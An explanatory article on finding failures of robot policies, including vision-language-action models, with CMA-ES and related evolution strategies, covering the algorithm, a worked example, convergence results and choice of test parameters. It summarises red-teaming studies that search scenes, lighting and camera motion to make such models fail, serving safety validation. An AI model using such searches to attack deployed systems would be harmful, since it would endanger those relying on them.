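# Finding failures of robot and control policies with CMA-ES and other evolution strategies

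## What a failure search is and why it often has no gradients

A failure search tests a robot or a controller by looking for conditions in which it goes wrong. The tester runs the system, usually in a simulator, scores how badly it did, and uses the scores to choose which conditions to try next. Engineers have searched this way for faults in aircraft collision avoidance systems and self-driving cars, and more recently in neural networks that control robot arms from camera images. Evolution strategies are one family of methods for choosing the next conditions. Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers developed the first ones in the 1960s. The best-known today is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which dates from 1996.

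In one task from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the arm has to pick up the bowl next to the plate. The program that turns observations into the arm's movements is its policy, in this case a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. One complete run of the policy, from the starting scene to success or timeout, is a rollout. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three such policies on ten LIBERO tasks, and in the standard scenes all three succeeded in 96 to 98% of rollouts. A search then moved the objects, the lamp and the camera and changed some colours, while a repair step kept the bowl close enough to the plate for the instruction to stay true. In scenes that CMA-ES found, the same policies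 succeeded in only 28%, 46% and 55% of new rollouts. The search had kept those scenes because the policy failed there at least once, so the percentages measure how often the policies succeed in the scenes it found, not how common such scenes are.

The test parameters, θ, are the numbers that a search may change, and n is how many there are. Zhao and colleagues had n = 25: two table coordinates for each object, six numbers for the camera's position and angle, three for the lamp's position, and six for the colours of the table and of reflected light. The failure loss L(θ) scores a test condition and is higher when the policy does worse. In its crudest form, it is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a success.

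A smaller search, over the lamp alone, used a richer loss. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, varied six properties of a spotlight: hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle. Their loss adds up the gripper's average distance from the path it takes under normal light, a weighted term for how far off it ends, and a fixed penalty if the task fails. A small VLA that succeeded in 81% of rollouts under normal light managed 15% under random spotlights and none under the spotlight that scored worst. (They searched with Bayesian optimisation, which is not an evolution strategy, but the problem is the same.)

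Policies differ in how sensitive they are to lighting. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the light for ten policies. The success rate of OpenVLA, which uses only an external camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4%, while that of its successor OpenVLA-OFT, which adds a wrist camera, fell from 97.1% to 85.8%. The policies in the simulated benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) kept 90 to 100% success through new shadows, colour shifts and 500-fold changes in light intensity. In *LIBERO-Plus*, moving the target object also hurt most of the policies badly, apparently because they had memorised its usual position. A tester rarely knows beforehand which parameters a given policy is sensitive to, which is much of the reason to search over several at once.

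### The problem as a maximisation

Written out, the search looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \mathbb{E}[L(\theta)]$$

where Θ is the allowed set, the range of conditions that the tester accepts as a fair test. The expectation is there because two rollouts in the same scene can end differently: the policy may draw its actions partly at random, and the simulator may add noise. If L is the crude score of 1 or 0, then E[L(θ)] is simply the policy's failure rate in scene θ. Nobody observes that rate directly. The tester runs the policy a few times in the scene and takes the average; Zhao and colleagues ran it four times.

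### Three goals that testers confuse

"Finding failures" can mean three different jobs, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for another. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set them apart with formulas. In the notation used here, with p(θ) for the probability that condition θ comes up in real use, they are:

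- **Falsification:** find any θ in Θ for which the policy fails.
- **Most-likely-failure analysis:** find the θ with the largest p(θ) among those for which the policy fails.
- **Failure probability estimation:** compute the chance that the policy fails when θ is drawn from p, that is $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}[\mathbf{1}\{\text{policy fails at } \theta\}]$.

In the survey, all this applies to disturbances that unfold over time, such as a gust of wind at every time step. A list of such gusts is also a θ with many entries.

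Falsification needs no p, which makes it the easiest job to set up but also the easiest to read too much into. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* that no car can avoid every possible accident, so a search that can make the other cars do anything will always produce a crash, and the crash may teach nothing. They therefore assign lower probabilities to odder behaviour. At each time step in their simulator, another driver makes a particular medium change of speed with probability 1 in 100 and a particular violent one with probability 1 in 1,000. A collision that needs one medium speed-up is then about ten times as likely as one that needs a single violent speed-up, and some 10,000 times as likely as one that needs two violent speed-ups. An engineer with limited time to fix failures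 should know which of these the search has found.

An evolution strategy that maximises E[L(θ)] is a falsifier that keeps searching after the first failure for the worst condition it can reach. That condition is often not the most likely one. For example, the arm may fail every time when the bowl is at the edge of its permitted range and the lamp is at table height, but only one time in five after a two-centimetre shift that happens daily.

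The failure rate at θ is measured in a single scene, whereas the failure probability P_fail covers everything the policy will meet. A policy can fail in every rollout under one lamp position and still fail only once in ten thousand rollouts in service. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about software in general: a counterexample proves that failure is possible but doesn't show whether the failure rate meets a required bound. A tester also can't estimate P_fail just by counting the failed rollouts in a search log, because the search favors scenes where the policy is likely to fail. The two tasks that involve p need their own methods, or at least a correction for how the search chose its samples.

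### Where the gradients go missing

The gradient of L lists how much the loss would change if each test parameter moved slightly. With it, the tester would know from one evaluation which way to shift the bowl, the lamp and the 20-odd other parameters, while a sampling method would need many evaluations to learn the same thing. To compute the gradient, the tester has to differentiate everything between θ and L. The parameters set up the scene, the renderer turns the scene into an image, the policy turns the image into an action, and the physics engine turns the action into a new scene. The last three stages repeat at every time step until the rollout ends and the scoring rule computes L. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all these stages, so a single stage without a derivative can make the whole gradient unavailable.

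Sometimes the gradient is unavailable because the policy is a black box, a system that the tester can run and observe but not look inside or differentiate. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) includes in its definition systems whose internals a supplier may conceal on purpose to protect proprietary information. Many VLAs have public weights, so anyone can differentiate those networks to find how the action changes with the pixels. A gradient with respect to the lamp also requires knowing how the lamp changes the pixels, which the network's derivatives don't provide.

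The tester needs the renderer for that, but the renderer in an ordinary robot simulator returns only an image, without derivatives. Differentiable renderers exist, but using one means rebuilding the test scenes in it, and even then a pixel changes abruptly when the edge of an object passes over it. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) chose CMA-ES because it needs only the model's outputs and works with a non-differentiable simulator.

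Contact poses a different problem, because a derivative may exist but be misleading. Suppose the gripper comes down on the rim of a bowl. If the bowl is a millimetre to the left, the fingers close around the rim and the lift succeeds. If it is a millimetre to the right, one finger lands on top of the rim, and the bowl tips over and rolls away. A derivative taken at either position describes how a small change would alter that lift or that roll, but it gives no sign of the abrupt switch from one outcome to the other.

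Gradients are harder to use over long sequences of steps. *BadWorld* (2026) describes an attack on world models, networks that generate the video a moving camera would see. Part of the attack searches for camera movements that make the generated video go wrong. Every component is a neural network, so gradients exist in principle, but calculating them through many generation steps takes too much compute and the results are erratic. The attack instead uses CMA-ES for the camera movements and keeps gradient steps for its inner loop. Whether gradients are usable can thus depend on which variable the tester wants to change, even within one system.

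The last obstacle to getting a gradient is the score. With a deterministic simulator and a pass/fail loss, L is 0 wherever the policy succeeds and 1 wherever it fails, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it does not exist. Randomness in the rollouts smooths the expected loss, so E[L(θ)] may well have a nonzero gradient, but the tester has to estimate it from a handful of runs. If the true failure rate in a scene is one half, the rate measured from four rollouts has a standard error of 0.25. A small nudge to the lamp changes the true rate by far less than that, so comparing results after nudging each parameter in turn mostly measures noise.

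### What blind sampling costs

The obvious method without gradients is to draw conditions at random from Θ and run the policy in each. If a fraction p of the conditions make it fail, then N independent runs find at least one failure with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

When p = 0.001, 500 random runs have about a 39% chance of finding a failure. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs, or about 3/p in general. At one minute per run, 3,000 runs take 50 hours on one machine. For a failure that affects one condition in ten thousand, a 95% chance requires about 30,000 runs, or three weeks. If 500 random runs find no failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.6%.

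The number of parameters n does not appear in the formula and matters only through its effect on p. Suppose the arm fails only if the bowl's left-right position, its distance from the robot and the lamp's height each fall in the worst tenth of their range. Then p is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the failure also needs the camera to be in the worst tenth of its range, p drops to 0.0001, but adding twenty parameters that don't affect the failure leaves p unchanged. Blind sampling therefore needs many trials to find failures that require several conditions at once.

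Many published failures of VLAs do not require a rare combination of conditions. When Liu and colleagues turned objects to random orientations, π0.5, one of the strongest policies in their test, failed in 35% of rollouts on average, against 4% in normal scenes. At the 35% rate, seven random runs give a 95% chance of finding a failure. Their CMA-ES search, with 10 samples in each of 50 rounds, raised the failure rate to 86%, but this compares an optimised orientation with the average random one. A fairer baseline would be the worst of 500 random orientations. Under changed light, the same policy failed in 5% of rollouts at random and 12% after the search, so there were few failures to find. Zhao and colleagues wanted scenes with both failures and successes, but when they drew all 25 parameters uniformly from their full ranges, the policies failed so consistently that the weakest of the three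 produced no such scenes. A tester can quickly find out which of these situations applies by running a small random batch before any search.

Where failures are rare, an evolution strategy can make better use of the same number of runs. It draws a batch of conditions from a probability distribution, runs the policy in each, ranks them by L, and moves the distribution towards the highest-ranked before it draws again. CMA-ES also learns the distribution's shape and orientation. The advantage comes from near-failures. In the example of the three worst tenths, a random sampler has to hit all three at once. Suppose that L measures how far from the rim the gripper closed, and that a badly placed lamp alone makes the grasp slightly less accurate. Scenes with that lamp height then rank higher, and the next batches gather around it. Only the other two coordinates still have to land in their worst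 tenths by chance, which happens once in 100 draws instead of once in 1,000. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, guided a search by how close each run came to breaking a requirement, and it found violations more consistently than uniform sampling did. This works only if L distinguishes near-failures from clear successes. If L is only pass or fail and nothing in the batch fails, all candidates tie, the ranking is arbitrary and the distribution drifts. The search may then do worse than blind sampling, because it covers one small neighbourhood instead of the whole of Θ. Zhao and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because four rollouts per scene allow so few different failure rates that candidates often tied, and they had to change the feedback they gave to CMA-ES.

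## How CMA-ES works, step by step

CMA-ES draws each batch of test conditions from a multivariate normal distribution, the n-dimensional version of the bell curve, where n is the number of test parameters. The mean m is a point in the space of test parameters, the search's current guess at a bad condition. The step size σ sets the distribution's overall width, and the covariance matrix C, an n × n table of numbers, sets its shape. The diagonal entries of C set how widely each parameter varies, and the other entries set how strongly pairs of parameters vary together. With two parameters, the lines of equal density are ellipses, and C determines how elongated they are and which way they tilt.

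The first evolution strategies kept the best candidates of each batch and changed them slightly at random to make the next. Later ones also adjusted the size of these random changes, and then the correlations between them. Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier published the first version of CMA-ES in 1996 and a fuller one in 2001. In 2003, Hansen and two others added an update that uses information from the whole batch at once. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) sets out the algorithm with default values for everything except the starting mean and step size. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (Gissler, Wolf and colleagues, 2024) reports that two Python implementations had together passed 60 million downloads by March 2024.

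### The loop

Each generation starts with λ random candidates:

$$\theta_i = m + \sigma\, y_i, \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad i = 1, \dots, \lambda$$

To draw y, a computer takes n independent standard normal numbers, stretches them along the axes of the ellipse and rotates the result into place. The tester then runs the policy in every θ and sorts the candidates by failure loss, highest first. Hansen writes the algorithm for minimisation, so a failure search minimises −L. The step that led to the highest loss is y₁:λ, the second highest y₂:λ, and so on.

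The mean moves to a weighted average of the top μ candidates, where μ is half of λ, rounded down:

$$\langle y \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + \sigma \langle y \rangle$$

The weight of the i-th best candidate is proportional to ln((λ+1)/2) − ln i, and the weights sum to one, so the best candidate has the most influence on the new mean. Averaging several candidates makes the move less dependent on one lucky draw. The amount of averaging is measured by μ_eff = 1/Σwᵢ², which equals μ when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as the best candidate's weight approaches 1.

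Next comes the step size. A single move of the mean reveals little about whether σ is right, but a series of moves does. If they keep pointing the same way, the search could have covered the ground in fewer, longer steps. If they keep cancelling out, the steps are too long. CMA-ES therefore keeps a fading sum of its recent moves, called an evolution path:

$$p_\sigma \leftarrow k(c_\sigma)\, C^{-1/2} \langle y \rangle + (1 - c_\sigma)\, p_\sigma, \qquad k(c) = \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}} \left[ 1 - (1 - c)^2 \right]}$$

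$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\left( \frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma} \left( \frac{\lVert p_\sigma \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathcal{N}(0, I) \rVert} - 1 \right) \right)$$

The constant c_σ sets how fast old moves fade, and d_σ damps the change in σ. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) turns the ellipse into a circle, so that a step along its long axis doesn't count as longer just because the cloud is wide there. The factor k(c_σ) scales each new move so that, if the ranking were random, the path would have the typical length of a standard normal vector. σ grows when the path is longer than that and shrinks when it is shorter.

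The last step updates the shape, using a second path without the squeeze:

$$p_c \leftarrow k(c_c)\, \langle y \rangle + (1 - c_c)\, p_c$$

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\, C + c_1\, p_c p_c^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_{i:\lambda}\, y_{i:\lambda}^{\mathsf T}$$

For any vector y, yyᵀ is the covariance matrix of a distribution that lies entirely on the line through y. Adding a little of it to C lengthens the ellipse in that direction and makes similar steps more likely in the next generation. The last term, the rank-μ update, adds such a matrix for each of the top candidates, and the middle term, the rank-one update, adds one for the path. Because yyᵀ is the same for y and −y, the rank-μ update can't distinguish steady progress from jumping back and forth. The path can, because steady moves add up in it and opposite moves cancel. Hansen finds the rank-μ update more important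 in large populations and the path more important in small ones.

The current version has two more refinements. A switch freezes the second path while the first path is unusually long, which keeps C from inflating when the initial σ was far too small. Since 2016, the default has also given negative weights to the bottom half of the candidates in the last sum, so the ellipse contracts in directions that led to low losses.

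### One generation by hand

Suppose the tester may move a bowl to the right by θ₁ and a lamp to the right by θ₂, each in units that suit it. The gripper misjudges the rim of the bowl when the lamp's shadow falls on it, which happens only if both move together. A failure loss with this behaviour is

$$L(\theta) = \theta_1 + \theta_2 - 2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2$$

It forms a ridge that climbs along the diagonal θ₁ = θ₂ and falls away steeply on both sides. The search starts at m = (0, 0) with σ = 1 and a circular cloud. For n = 2 the default population is six, and the top three count. Six draws might come out like this:

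| Candidate | θ₁ | θ₂ | L | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.52 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.88 | 0.08 |
| D | −1.1 | −1.3 | −2.48 | 0 |
| E | −0.9 | 0.7 | −5.32 | 0 |
| F | 1.2 | −0.8 | −7.60 | 0 |

The new mean is 0.64 × A + 0.28 × B + 0.08 × C, which is (1.05, 0.98) when calculated with unrounded weights. The loss at the mean rises from 0 to 2.02. Candidate F moved the bowl almost as far as A did but moved the lamp in the opposite direction, and it ranked last.

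With these weights, μ_eff is 2.03, and the default formulas give c_σ = 0.45 and d_σ = 1.45. Both paths start at zero. The first path now has length 1.70, which is longer than the 1.25 expected for a vector of two independent standard normal numbers, so σ grows by 12%, to 1.12.

For the shape, c₁ = 0.155 and c_μ = 0.058. The second path is (1.38, 1.30). Using only the positive weights, the new matrix is

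$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.17 & 0.35 \\ 0.35 & 1.11 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entry has risen from zero to 0.35, with 0.28 coming from the path and 0.07 from the three individual steps. The circle has become an ellipse whose long axis lies at 43 degrees, close to the ridge's 45. With the new σ, the cloud's standard deviation is 1.36 along the ridge and 0.99 across it, so nearly all the growth is in the useful direction. The next six candidates will more often move the bowl and lamp together. This ridge has no top, so later generations would keep lengthening the cloud and moving it uphill until it reached the edge of the allowed set Θ.

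### Why the shape takes so long to learn

In 25 dimensions, one generation provides much less information about the shape. A symmetric n × n matrix has n(n+1)/2 free entries, which is 3 for n = 2 but 325 for n = 25. The default population size, λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ (the brackets mean rounding down), grows much more slowly.

If C were computed only from the six best candidates of the latest generation, their steps would span at most six directions in a 25-dimensional space. The next generation would not vary in the other 19, and the search could never leave that six-dimensional subspace. By Hansen's rule of thumb, estimating a usable matrix from a single generation requires a μ_eff of about 10n, which for n = 25 means around 1,000 candidates per generation. CMA-ES spreads the estimate over many small generations, with c₁ ≈ 2/n² and c_μ ≈ μ_eff/n², so the time needed to renew the matrix grows with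 the number of entries. The best exponent of n in c_μ is not settled. Hansen reports that μ_eff/n² is rather cautious for large n and that μ_eff/n^1.5 is slightly beyond the limit of stability.

These figures come from the default formulas with positive weights only. The memory of C is the number of recent generations that supply about 63% of its content.

| n | λ | Free entries in C | Share of C replaced per generation | Memory of C in generations | Candidates tested in that time |
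|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 15% | 7 | 47 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 3.5% | 28 | 280 |
| 25 | 13 | 325 | 0.9% | 112 | 1,450 |

*Eva-VLA* ran its search for 50 generations. With 25 parameters, a search of that length would still have 64% of its starting circle in the matrix C. It would have moved its mean and tuned its step size σ, but learned only part of the shape. The step size reacts much faster because its path averages over about six generations at n = 25. This difference in speed is one reason CMA-ES controls σ separately from C.

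The second path can help CMA-ES learn C faster. When the loss has one dominant direction, as a ridge does, steady moves in that direction make the path long, and a longer path changes C more. On cigar-shaped test functions, the number of evaluations needed to learn a nearly optimal shape then grows in proportion to n, even though c₁ is of order 1/n².

### What depends on the ranking and what doesn't

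CMA-ES uses the losses only to sort the candidates. Replacing L with its cube, its logarithm (where L is positive) or any other strictly increasing function of L therefore does not change any later candidate, given the same random numbers. This is useful in failure search, where the units of L are often arbitrary. For example, a tester who scores a run by how far the gripper missed doesn't have to decide whether a 4 cm miss is twice or four times as bad as a 2 cm miss.

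The invariance holds only for the final score, not for the values used to compute it. For example, changing the fixed penalty for a failed task in the spotlight loss of Watanabe and colleagues can reorder the candidates. Transforming losses before averaging them over repeated rollouts can also change the ranking. Suppose one scene gives losses of 0 and 10 in two rollouts and another gives 4 and 4. The first scene has the higher average loss, 5 against 4. If the tester takes the square root of each loss before averaging, the second scene has the higher average, 2 against 1.58.

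The search also behaves the same if the tester rotates the coordinate system of the test parameters and rotates the starting point with it. So in principle it doesn't matter whether a policy's weakness lies along one parameter, such as lamp height, or along a mixture of lamp, bowl and camera positions. The same applies to stretching the parameters, if the tester stretches the starting cloud too. In practice nobody knows the right starting cloud. Hansen notes that performance becomes uniform across such versions of a problem only after the algorithm has adapted, which can take over a thousand candidates according to the table above. Putting the parameters on comparable scales beforehand saves that effort.

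Ranking also discards how far apart the losses are. If candidate A in the worked example had scored 252 instead of 2.52, the new mean, width and ellipse would be the same. A violent collision that ranks first in its generation gets the same weight as a near miss that ranks first in another. Even if the six losses differed only in the fifth decimal place, the top candidate would still get a weight of 0.64. CMA-ES also compares candidates only within a generation. It doesn't keep the best one found so far, so a tester who wants the worst failure of the whole search has to log every candidate.

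When all the losses tie, the search drifts, but with no preferred direction in the mean, the covariance matrix or the logarithm of σ. Hansen advises stopping when the loss is flat and rethinking how to compute it.

### The update as a gradient step

The formulas look like a collection of tricks, but a large part of them follows from one principle. Instead of asking how L changes when θ moves, consider the average loss over the whole cloud, with Σ = σ²C as its full covariance:

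$$J(m, \Sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(m, \Sigma)}[L(\theta)]$$

J is smooth in m and Σ even if L is a cliff. For a pass/fail loss, J is the share of the cloud in which the policy fails, and that share changes gradually as the cloud slides over the boundary. Its gradient requires no derivative of L, because

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[ L(\theta)\, \nabla \log p(\theta) \big]$$

where p is the density of the cloud, a formula that the searcher knows exactly. An average over the sampled candidates estimates the right-hand side.

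*Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) explains why following this gradient directly works badly. For the mean, ∇log p is Σ⁻¹(θ − m). In one dimension with σ = 0.1, a candidate one standard deviation from the mean contributes 0.1/0.01 = 10, a hundred times the width of the cloud. With σ = 10, such a candidate contributes 10/100 = 0.1, a hundredth of the width. The search therefore becomes unstable as the cloud narrows around a peak and barely moves while the cloud is wide.

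The fix is to measure a change to the cloud by how much the distribution changes, not by how much the numbers in m and Σ change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The direction that raises J fastest per unit of divergence is the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. That matrix describes how quickly the divergence grows as m and Σ change. For the mean of a normal distribution, the inverse is Σ, which cancels the problematic Σ⁻¹ in the ordinary gradient and leaves θ − m. For the covariance, the result is (θ − m)(θ − m)ᵀ − Σ. When rank-based weights replace the raw losses, the first expression gives the CMA-ES update of the mean and the second gives the rank-μ update of the covariance.

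*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) derives the rank-based weights from the same framework instead of adding them afterwards. It replaces each candidate's loss with a function of its quantile, the share of the current cloud that scores better. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) proves that a chosen quantile of the loss, such as the level that the top quarter of the cloud exceeds, improves monotonically for any learning rate up to 1. This guarantee can only apply to exact averages over the cloud, because a few random candidates can always move one generation in the wrong direction. The derivation leaves out the two evolution paths, and therefore the step-size rule and the rank-one update that use them. The support for these parts comes from experiments and the reasoning about steady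 and cancelling steps.

### Three relatives

The cross-entropy method repeatedly keeps the top candidates and fits a new normal distribution to them. It is a special case of the framework of Ollivier and colleagues, with a very large time step. It has no step size or evolution paths, and each fit uses only the current generation. It measures the spread of the top candidates around their own new mean, whereas CMA-ES measures their steps from the old mean.

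That last difference can stop a search early. Suppose the loss rises steadily in one direction and the method keeps the top third of a very large batch. The mean moves up the slope by 1.09 standard deviations, but the survivors' spread around the new mean, in the direction of the slope, is only 0.53 of the old spread. Each move is therefore about half as long as the one before, and the mean travels only about 2.3 of the original standard deviations in total, however far the slope continues. If the spread is measured from the old mean instead, it is 1.21 times the old spread, so the cloud gets longer in that direction. Hansen shows the same contrast with 50 survivors out of 150 and warns that small populations are especially vulnerable. The difference is marginal when the population is large and the starting cloud is wide enough to contain the failure already.

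With the six candidates of the worked example, the cross-entropy method would weight A, B and C equally and move the mean to (0.53, 0.53). Its new sampling distribution would have a standard deviation of 1.25 along the ridge and 0.31 across it. It would adapt much faster than CMA-ES does, and here the result happens to be right. But the distribution is estimated from only three points, and a different draw could have produced an equally thin ellipse pointing the wrong way.

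Natural evolution strategies follow the natural gradient explicitly. The version with a full covariance matrix adapts the mean, width and orientation of the distribution, as CMA-ES does, and uses almost the same rank-based weights. Unlike CMA-ES, it has no evolution paths, and it represents the covariance matrix as a matrix exponential so that no update can make the matrix invalid. Wierstra and colleagues also describe a way to save evaluations, which is useful when the simulator is slow. Successive distributions overlap, so the search can keep some of the old candidates with their scores and run only enough new ones to make the batch match the new distribution. If the rollouts are random, though, a candidate that is kept also keeps any high score it got by luck. Other natural evolution strategies adapt a separate width for each parameter but not the orientation, or sample from distributions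 with heavier tails.

The simplest relative is the one that OpenAI researchers used to train policies. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, searched over the weights of a neural network for a policy that does well, where a failure search looks for conditions in which a fixed policy does badly. Their cloud is isotropic, meaning circular in every direction, and only its mean moves:

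$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda \sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{\lambda} F_i\, \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here F_i is the score of candidate m + σεᵢ after conversion to ranks, and α is a learning rate. The candidates come in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, which reduces the noise in the sum. The researchers saw no benefit from adapting σ and kept it fixed. Workers that share random seeds have to exchange only scores, so the method could run on 1,440 workers at once. At that scale, it trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes.

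Omitting C was the natural choice there, because for a million weights the matrix would have about 500 billion free entries. That reason doesn't apply to 25 test parameters. On the bowl-and-lamp ridge, the isotropic strategy would move its mean uphill but keep drawing candidates from a circle of the same size around it, and many would fall off the ridge. Because σ is fixed, it also has to suit the problem from the start. Isotropic candidates lie about σ√n from the mean, so the same σ places them further away as n grows. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) shows that, in the high-dimensional limit, their average reflects the local slope only if σ shrinks faster than 1/√n.

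| Method | Overall width | Shape and orientation | Memory of earlier generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Adapts it through a path | Learns a full matrix gradually | Two paths and the old matrix |
| Cross-entropy method | Refits it as part of the matrix | Refits a full matrix each time | None in the basic version |
| Natural evolution strategies, full version | Adapts it by natural gradient | Learns a full matrix gradually | The old matrix |
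| Salimans and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed circle | The mean only |

### What is proved about convergence

The usual standard for a method of this kind is linear convergence, which means that the distance to the peak shrinks on average by the same factor in every generation. According to *Theory of Evolution Strategies*, this is the best class of convergence that an algorithm using only ranks can achieve, and pure random search is in a slower class. On the simplest round peak, an evolution strategy at its best gets closer by a factor of about 1.28 for every n candidates, so with n = 25 it needs about 230 candidates to get ten times closer. To get ten times closer, uniform random sampling needs about 10²⁵ times as many candidates as it has already drawn.

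For CMA-ES itself, linear convergence was observed for more than twenty years before it was proved. A proof was difficult because the mean, the width, the matrix and the paths all influence one another. The approach that eventually worked follows the ratio (m − θ*)/σ, the distance to the peak θ* measured in current step sizes. If this ratio settles into a stable random pattern while log σ falls at a steady average rate, the log of the distance must fall at the same rate. In 2024, Gissler and colleagues established some properties that this argument needs for full CMA-ES. Gissler's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Linear convergence of evolution strategies with covariance matrix adaptation*, completed the proof for functions whose contours are ellipsoids. It also proves that, on quadratic functions, C comes to approximate the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. The cloud therefore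 becomes long in directions where the loss changes slowly and thin in directions where it changes fast, as it began to do on the bowl-and-lamp ridge after one generation.

The failure loss of a robot policy may have many peaks, whereas an ellipsoidal function has only one. The newest result, in Gissler's (2026) *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima by coupling with quadratic models*, covers functions with many peaks, but for a simpler algorithm that adapts its mean and step size without a covariance matrix or evolution paths. If the algorithm starts close enough to a smooth local optimum with a small enough σ, it converges linearly to that optimum with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The probability can't equal 1 because sampling from a normal distribution always has some chance of moving the search out of the neighbourhood. The theorem requires slower learning and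 heavier damping than the usual defaults, although Gissler expects it to hold for the defaults too.

The local optimum in this theorem need not be the worst failure, or a failure at all. Gissler's experiments used Rastrigin's function, a standard test function with a regular grid of local optima, in ten dimensions. Runs that started 0.05 from a local optimum with σ = 0.01 converged to it, whether or not it was the global optimum. A failure search that starts with a small cloud around the normal scene can likewise settle on a slightly harder scene that the policy still handles. This is one reason to start with a wide cloud and to restart from other points.

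The theorem also assumes that the loss is deterministic, and twice differentiable near the optimum. Many robot simulations violate these assumptions because contact makes the loss jump and random rollouts make it noisy. None of these results shows that CMA-ES will find a failure whenever one exists, so a search that finds none doesn't prove the policy safe.

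## Choosing what the search may change

A failure search can only find failures that its test parameters can produce. If θ contains only the settings of the lamp and the camera, the search can't reveal that the arm drops a bowl with a slightly thicker rim. A search over backgrounds alone would have made OpenVLA-OFT look reliable on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the LIBERO scenes in seven ways. When Fei and colleagues changed the background, the policy still succeeded in at least 92% of rollouts in three of the four groups of tasks, but its success rate in the same groups fell to between 25 and 40% when they changed the arm's starting position.

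Policies differ in which change hurts them most. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran six newer policies on the same benchmark. Their average success was 58% under camera changes and 60% under robot changes, while lighting changes barely lowered it. One policy did worst with a moved camera (40%) and another with a changed robot (38%). The strongest systems now withstand all seven kinds of change. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) describes an agent that learns each task from a demonstration video and succeeds in 95.8% of the altered scenes. To find failures in such a system, a tester has to search over combinations of changes, or over properties the benchmark leaves out, such as an object's shape or weight.

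### The usual kinds of parameter

**Initial states** are the positions and speeds at the start of a rollout. According to *OFlow* (2026), LIBERO-Plus varies the robot by randomly changing the arm's starting joint angles, which are seven numbers for a typical arm. The tester could instead choose the gripper's starting position and solve for the joint angles, which makes it easier to keep the gripper above the table.

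An **object's pose** takes three numbers if the object stands upright on a table (two coordinates and a rotation) and six if it may lie at any angle. LIBERO-Plus also adds unrelated objects as distractions.

**Lighting and camera pose** affect a policy only through the images it receives. The benchmark varies the diffuse light, the direction of the light source and the highlights on surfaces, and turns shadows on or off. *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes its camera changes as random offsets in position and orientation, which take six numbers per camera. A tester could also treat every pixel as a parameter, but n would then be in the tens of thousands.

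**Physical constants** include friction, mass and motor delay. **Other agents' motion** can include when another car changes lane and how hard it then brakes. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on searches of this kind. In their framework, a self-driving car must cope with some misbehaviour by others, but anything worse lies outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions it is built for. They know of no method for defining that domain completely, so whether a crash counts as the car's failure can remain a matter of judgement.

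**Disturbance signals** change during the rollout. A throttle signal with 100 values per second has 3,000 values in 30 seconds, far too many for CMA-ES to learn a covariance matrix, so testers describe the signal with a few control points. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo, 2020) uses CMA-ES to find throttle and brake signals that make a simulated car break requirements on its speed, gear and engine speed, and writes each signal as a finite set of bounded numbers. If each pedal holds one value for six seconds at a time, two pedals need ten parameters for 30 seconds. Such a search cannot find a failure that requires braking for only two seconds.

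### Scales, angles, categories and bounds

CMA-ES starts with one step size σ for all parameters, so their units matter. Suppose the bowl may move 0.1 metres either way and the lamp's hue may take any value from 0 to 360 degrees. With σ = 0.3 in raw units, about three quarters of the candidates put the bowl outside its range, while the hue hardly changes at all. The usual remedy is to search over numbers u between 0 and 1 and convert them just before the rollout:

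$$\theta_j = l_j + u_j\,(h_j - l_j)$$

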